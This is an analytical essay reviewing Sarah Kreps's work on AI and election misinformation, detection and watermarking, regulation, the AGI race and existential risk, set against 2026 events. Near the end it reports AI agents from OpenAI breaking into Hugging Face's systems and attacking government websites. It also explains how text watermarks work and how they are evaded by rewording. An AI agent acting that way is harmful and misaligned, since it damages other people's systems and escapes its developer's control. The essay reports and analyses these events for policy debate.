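Alarm about AI may itself be doing some of the damage. In a poll before the 2024 vote, 53% of Americans said AI misinformation would affect who won, though there was no evidence for it. In *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 American adults and found that four in five were at least somewhat worried about AI's role in election misinformation. Such worry doesn't necessarily mean lost trust, since worried readers may just check more carefully. But Tucker and Messing cite a study in which news coverage of fake news lowered trust in the media, which gives some support to Kreps's concern that warnings can be self-fulfilling.

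Jackson and Woolley (2025) differ from both sides in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, arguing that attention should move from the 2024 elections to slower dangers. They predict that AI could erode representative democracy by replacing political communication, concentrate wealth and power, and further weaken the businesses that produce reliable news. Their worry about news is close to Kreps's worry about trust, but they blame economics more than fakes. Weak news economics would explain why people lose reliable information even if they never see a deepfake.

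These predictions are harder to check than the fears about 2024 because they have no deadline. Simon and Altay would probably welcome the shift in focus away from deepfakes, since they also think panic about AI distracts from older threats such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials. They might still ask how much of the decline in reliable news is due to AI. Kreps's argument does at least have a testable implication, that people who see more AI fakes will be less likely to believe true news.

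### The 2026 midterms

Before the November 2026 midterms, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Kreps and McCain had described this kind of operation in their article on GPT-2. Some legitimate outlets published the stories, which is good evidence for Kreps's claim that AI makes propaganda more fluent, since editors accepted the text as professional work. This does not show that the stories persuaded voters, and The Record reported in October 2026 that the same operators' AI-written comments on social media seemed to draw little attention.

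A case in Texas is closer to her worry about trust. On October 20, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims. A voter who checked the story using those tools could have been told it was true. Kreps's early work was about readers who take a fake at face value. This problem is harder because it also affects careful readers.

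Chatbots did better when the falsehood was already well known. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, they consistently disputed election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves.

Campaigns are also starting to use chatbots to talk with voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that these systems could give people false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. These chatbots also bring the persuasion experiments closer to real politics, since people choose to talk to them. Still, many of those people probably support the candidate already.

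Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions remained about how reliable and effective AI is in elections. To answer Kreps's main question, researchers would need to follow the same voters through a campaign, record which AI-made content they saw, and test whether they became less willing to believe true reports. Counting AI-made ads or the money spent on them will not answer it, because neither measures effect.

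## What she asks of AI companies, platforms and governments

In 2023, Kreps and Kriner proposed ways for AI companies, elected officials and citizens to counter AI-written deception. They wanted companies to limit what their models will write, be open about how the models work, and help others detect AI text. Officials would work closely with the companies, and citizens would check what they read. Since then, Kreps has written mostly about governments, and she has come to doubt that they can regulate AI well.

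### Limits set by companies

Kreps thinks AI companies are learning faster than social media platforms, which took years to accept responsibility for their content. Her example is ChatGPT's refusal to explain how someone could misuse generative AI against nuclear command and control.

That is easy to refuse, because few people have a good reason to ask for it. Political deception is harder to refuse. A letter against gun control is ordinary when one citizen wants it, and becomes astroturfing only when somebody sends a thousand versions under invented names. A company can't tell the difference from a single request, but it may be able to from an account's activity. OpenAI has already disrupted several propaganda campaigns that used its tools, and this kind of monitoring addresses Kreps's worry better than limits on content do.

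Someone also has to choose the limits, and Kreps and Kriner raised but left open the question of who decides what is ethical in a divided society. They noted that OpenAI was consulting outside researchers about which topics to rule out and how its models should describe politicians' positions. They also wanted elected officials involved, although politicians have an interest in how a chatbot describes them.

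In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic wanted to restrict how the Pentagon used its Claude models. Kreps discussed the case in a podcast interview, The Progress Network's *Why AI and Drones Won’t Bring the Apocalypse*. She was surprised that the company objected after working on military systems since 2024. She suggested that a company that dislikes military uses should stay out of the work, because the government will invoke national security and a competitor will take the contract. In 2023 she had wanted companies to build ethical values into their models, but by 2026 she doubted that they could hold the government, their most powerful customer, to those values.

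### How detection and watermarking work

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and picks among the more likely ones, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Detection software can measure this predictability, or learn to distinguish human from AI writing using labeled examples of both. Kreps and Kriner wrote in a March 2023 Brookings article that such software could be right close to 90% of the time.

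Software that detects AI-written email is less useful than it sounds. Suppose an office gets 1,000 emails, 50 of them from AI, and the software correctly identifies 90% of each kind. It will flag 45 AI emails and 95 from real people, so about two-thirds of the flagged emails are false alarms. If AI wrote half the mail, the software would flag 450 AI emails and only 50 human ones, so detection works best against the mass campaigns that Kreps fears most. An office that knows its software's error rates can also estimate how much of its mail comes from AI, even if it can't be sure about any one email.

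A model adds a watermark as it writes. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next words into a "green" half and a "red" half at each step, and the model picks green words more often. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can count the green words. In 200 words of ordinary writing, 100 would be green, give or take seven. A count of 140 would be very unlikely by chance.

False alarms are therefore rare, but a propagandist can avoid the mark by rewording the text or using a model without one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, make this easy. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Kreps welcomed the Trump administration's support for such models because outsiders can audit them. She does not discuss how they affect her earlier hopes for watermarking.

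In a later check by the Technology Policy Institute, detection software rated only two of 144 federal comments as fully AI-written. Software that wrongly flagged 10% of human texts would have flagged about 14, even if people had written them all. This suggests fewer false accusations than the 2023 figure implied. But nobody knew who had written the comments, so the check can't show how much AI text the software missed.

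Voters have worse tools, as the chatbots' failures in the Brennan Center's tests showed. Specialized software may do better, but a watermark won't help voters if the chatbots they use can't read it.

### What citizens can check

Kreps and Kriner also wanted campaigns to teach digital literacy, the skill of judging what one reads and sees online. Part of their advice was to learn how AI writes. They quoted a bland ChatGPT answer about the location of American missile silos and compared ChatGPT's usual style to that of a school essay. This advice no longer works well, since users can ask newer models for a different style.

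Their other advice was to compare a doubtful story or image across several outlets, as people could have done with the fake picture of the pope in a designer puffer coat. This can work even when the fake is convincing, but it requires reliable sources. The chatbots that repeated the false claims about Talarico would not have helped.

Kreps and Kriner acknowledge that people are less likely to check a story that fits their politics, and that those who distrust everything may stop believing true reports. The second problem matters more if, as Simon and Altay argue, people already doubt true news too much. Teaching people to find reliable sources therefore looks safer than giving general warnings about fakes.

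### The framework written with Adi Rao

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. Kreps and Kriner called the commitments a step in the right direction but did not say what should come next.

Kreps and Adi Rao offered a way of choosing one later that year. Their "SETO Loop", which they summarized in Brookings' *How to systemically think about AI regulation*, takes policymakers through four decisions:

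1. **Scope:** what exactly is the problem, and does the rule protect individuals, a market, the nation or humanity?
2. **Existing regulation:** where do current laws fall short, anywhere from raw materials for chips to the finished product?
3. **Tool:** what kind of rule would work best?
4. **Organization:** who should make the rule, and how quickly will it need to change?

HealthExec's *A modest proposal to rally AI regulators around a simple game plan* sets out the five kinds of tool Kreps and Rao considered for the third decision. A total ban is simple but may drive companies abroad. Taxes and punishments are complicated by the difficulty of assigning blame, for instance when a self-driving car hits someone. "Blueprint" rules forbid a particular feature, as gun laws do with bump stocks, and could stop AI systems from making decisions based on race. Disclosure rules could make companies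 reveal what data they use, but Kreps and Rao admit that nobody can readily explain how a model turns data into an answer, which makes it hard to provide the transparent algorithms Kreps had asked for with Kriner. They credit the last tool, voluntary rules, with encouraging cooperation.

Kreps and Rao considered bans and fines futile for generative AI because it is already widespread and crosses borders easily. They also warned that hasty rules could soon be out of date and help China. Their argument is good against outlawing the technology but weaker against punishing harmful uses. California's 2026 law against using AI to fake messages to government, for example, punishes only that use. It could still deter a consultant in Los Angeles, though it will miss some offenders abroad.

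The loop is a useful checklist, especially for lawmakers inclined to regulate "AI" as one thing. Kreps later recalled a meeting at a technology company where 30 experts each named a different issue as the most important. But two people can follow all four steps and still disagree, because the loop includes no standard for how much regulation a given level of risk justifies.

### Her case against relying on Congress

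Kreps (2024) argues in the Lawfare article *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* that Congress is often the wrong body to regulate new technology. Few members have the training, and only 7% of those in the 2017–2019 Congress reported a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Voters also rarely ask them to act, and technology did not appear among Americans' top concerns in two decades of Gallup polls. Congress therefore relies on "fire alarms", waiting for the public or interest groups to complain before it responds.

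Kreps doesn't find this very worrying, because old laws often cover new technology. Courts can apply the Copyright Act of 1976 to AI training, for example. She also thinks users, journalists, investors and developers do much of the regulating themselves. In 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, a feature that told people what their friends had bought on other websites. A security researcher exposed how it worked, almost 70,000 people signed a petition, advertisers withdrew, and Facebook soon let users turn it off.

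Kreps says none of this happened within a legislative or regulatory framework. But she also reports that users sued and Facebook closed Beacon and paid $9.5 million to settle. The lawsuits depended on laws and courts, so Beacon is a better example of public and legal pressure working together than of public pressure replacing law.

Legal writers disagree about her larger point. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) supports it and disputes the common belief that fast technological change requires equally fast lawmaking. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare old laws to quick patches on bad software, each of which makes the next repair harder. They therefore want Congress to create a new expert agency. Old laws may well settle who owns a picture or who pays for an accident, but they are less likely to let inspectors into a laboratory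 before something goes wrong.

### From voluntary promises to binding rules

In the same Lawfare article, Kreps was encouraged by the companies' own efforts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop safety norms, and Microsoft had a unit for trustworthy AI. Microsoft's research arm was also a partner of her institute. She acknowledged that cynics might call these efforts virtue signaling, but expected the public, investors and regulators to help keep companies within ethical limits.

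Miles Brundage, her co-author on the GPT-2 study, gave reasons for doubt in his chapter of the 2025 collection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that let it relax safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers typically had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change but blames competition for part of it.

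The events of summer 2026 exposed a larger gap. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes further attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. Kreps's informal regulators need to see a product, as Facebook's users saw Beacon, but the models responsible for these attacks were still in research and testing. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law must cover how companies develop AI as well as what they release, and for this kind of danger their case is stronger than Kreps's.

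Some members of the public have also begun to raise the alarm about AI. *Making Sense of AI Dread* (Barrett, 2026) describes a meeting in suburban New Jersey where residents questioned their representative about AI systems that improve themselves and take over the world. One meeting is weak evidence of national opinion, but if such worry is common, Kreps's theory implies that Congress now has a reason to act.

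Kreps still worries more about acting too soon than too late. In the 2026 interview she said the European Union's AI Act now largely looked premature, since the worst fears had not come true and Europe had fallen far behind in AI. She gave no evidence that the Act caused the lag. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that calls to wait for evidence have helped industries delay regulation before, and proposes that the first rules should aim to uncover risks. Such rules would suit Kreps's approach well, because the first step of the SETO Loop requires good information about who is in danger and how badly.

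### The disruption cycle

Kreps's latest book, *Harnessing Disruption*, offers a general theory of how societies respond to new technology, through a cycle of emergence, early warnings, crisis, agenda-setting and institutional response. Her example of a successful response is nuclear arms control, and her example of one that came too late or failed is social media. Oxford University Press is the publisher, but booksellers list different dates: Booktopia advertised the hardback for October 1, 2026, while Schweitzer expects it around January 5, 2027. January is more likely, since publishers postpone books more often than they bring them forward.

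Applied to AI at the end of 2026, the stages look roughly like this:

| Stage | Events | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 |
| Early warnings | Kreps and colleagues publish the GPT-2 study; industry leaders warn of extinction | 2020 and 2023 |
| Crisis | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 2026 |
| Agenda-setting | AI executives meet President Trump; writers propose binding rules and a new agency | September to December 2026 |
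| Institutional response | Voluntary commitments, Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act | From July 2023 |

By this reading, the United States is setting its agenda, and the next step is a lasting response. But several major responses came before the crisis, and some warnings came before ChatGPT. Kreps could reply that the stages overlap or that the earlier measures were too weak to count, but either reply would make the cycle harder to test.

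The cycle is more useful for describing events than for predicting them. It doesn't specify how long any stage lasts, and it fits both arms control and the failure to govern social media. It might fit even if no crisis occurs, since Kreps suggested in the interview that early warnings sometimes prevent the disasters they describe. To make predictions, she would need to say in advance which conditions lead to a good response. The publisher's description mentions institutional readiness, market forces and public pressure, which are reasonable candidates.

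Her two main cases are also hard to reconcile with her Lawfare article. She counts nuclear weapons as a success and social media as a failure. Congress passed a new law for nuclear weapons in 1946 but never passed one on how social media companies moderate content. Yet in 2024 she wrote that the Communications Decency Act of 1996 had proved preferable to any alternative for governing social media. Two cases can't prove that new laws work, but these give little reason to think existing laws are enough.

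The nuclear success may also be hard to repeat. By Kreps's account, the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises and several near misses before 1962. Inspectors could later count missiles, but AI developers can hide or copy code. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. However, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works, finds that such analogies can inform policy even when the technologies differ.

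Kreps says an agreement limiting exports of large armed drones worked fairly well, but manufacturers turned to smaller ones that fell below its threshold. AI companies could similarly build smaller models to avoid any rule that applies only above a certain model size.

### The race to AGI

In her 2025 chapter, Kreps argues that faster progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make the world safer. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. Countries often end up in crises because they misread each other, and they can't easily see how far a rival's AI has advanced. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. Faster development that rivals could observe would shorten it, and AGI itself might help leaders foresee how an opponent would react.

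Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments and competitors can see test results, computing use and other signs of progress, but admits that a country may gain by hiding them. Brundage argues in the same collection that racing encourages developers to cut corners on safety and security. He expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then has been closer to his forecast. If he is right, the uncertain period is already short, and shortening it further would achieve much less.

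### Existential risk

In 2023 Kreps and Kriner wrote that an existential threat from generative AI was not plausibly imminent, or even necessarily plausible. They had in mind the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that destroys everything in its way to make more paperclips. Kreps was slightly more open to the possibility in her Lawfare article, where she called the risks uncertain and said AI "might never" pose the same existential risk as nuclear weapons. She added that there is no clear line between AI that is a useful tool and AI that is too dangerous to build. In 2025 she accepted that AGI would bring "serious risks", but did not say that extinction was one of them.

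In the 2026 interview, Kreps said she used to be a "doomer" until she noticed that none of the disasters she had studied or predicted had happened. She criticized AI executives who predict catastrophe by a certain date and then move the date, because each missed date makes it harder to build a coalition for sensible rules. Barrett also distrusts the executives' warnings of doom and sees them as a way to divert attention.

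Others think the danger is close. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, TheWrap reported. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends spending most effort on more urgent risks, but says policymakers need to understand the existential threat as AI approaches human abilities. By September 2026, the question was prominent enough that Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026) collected views from scholars across the institution.

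Kreps is right that false precision damages trust, but a wrong date doesn't show that the danger isn't real. Past survival is also weak evidence about the risk of extinction, since nobody would be around to observe an extinction that had already happened. And if warnings helped prevent earlier disasters, as she suggests, that is a reason to take new warnings seriously.

She also said in the interview that AI had probably passed its steepest period of change, and that agents mattered less than the first wave of chatbots. The Hugging Face attack, which she did not mention, makes that view of agents hard to defend. The attack came nowhere near causing human extinction, but AI agents caused harm that their developer had failed to prevent, which is a more concrete worry than the paperclip machine she dismissed in 2023.
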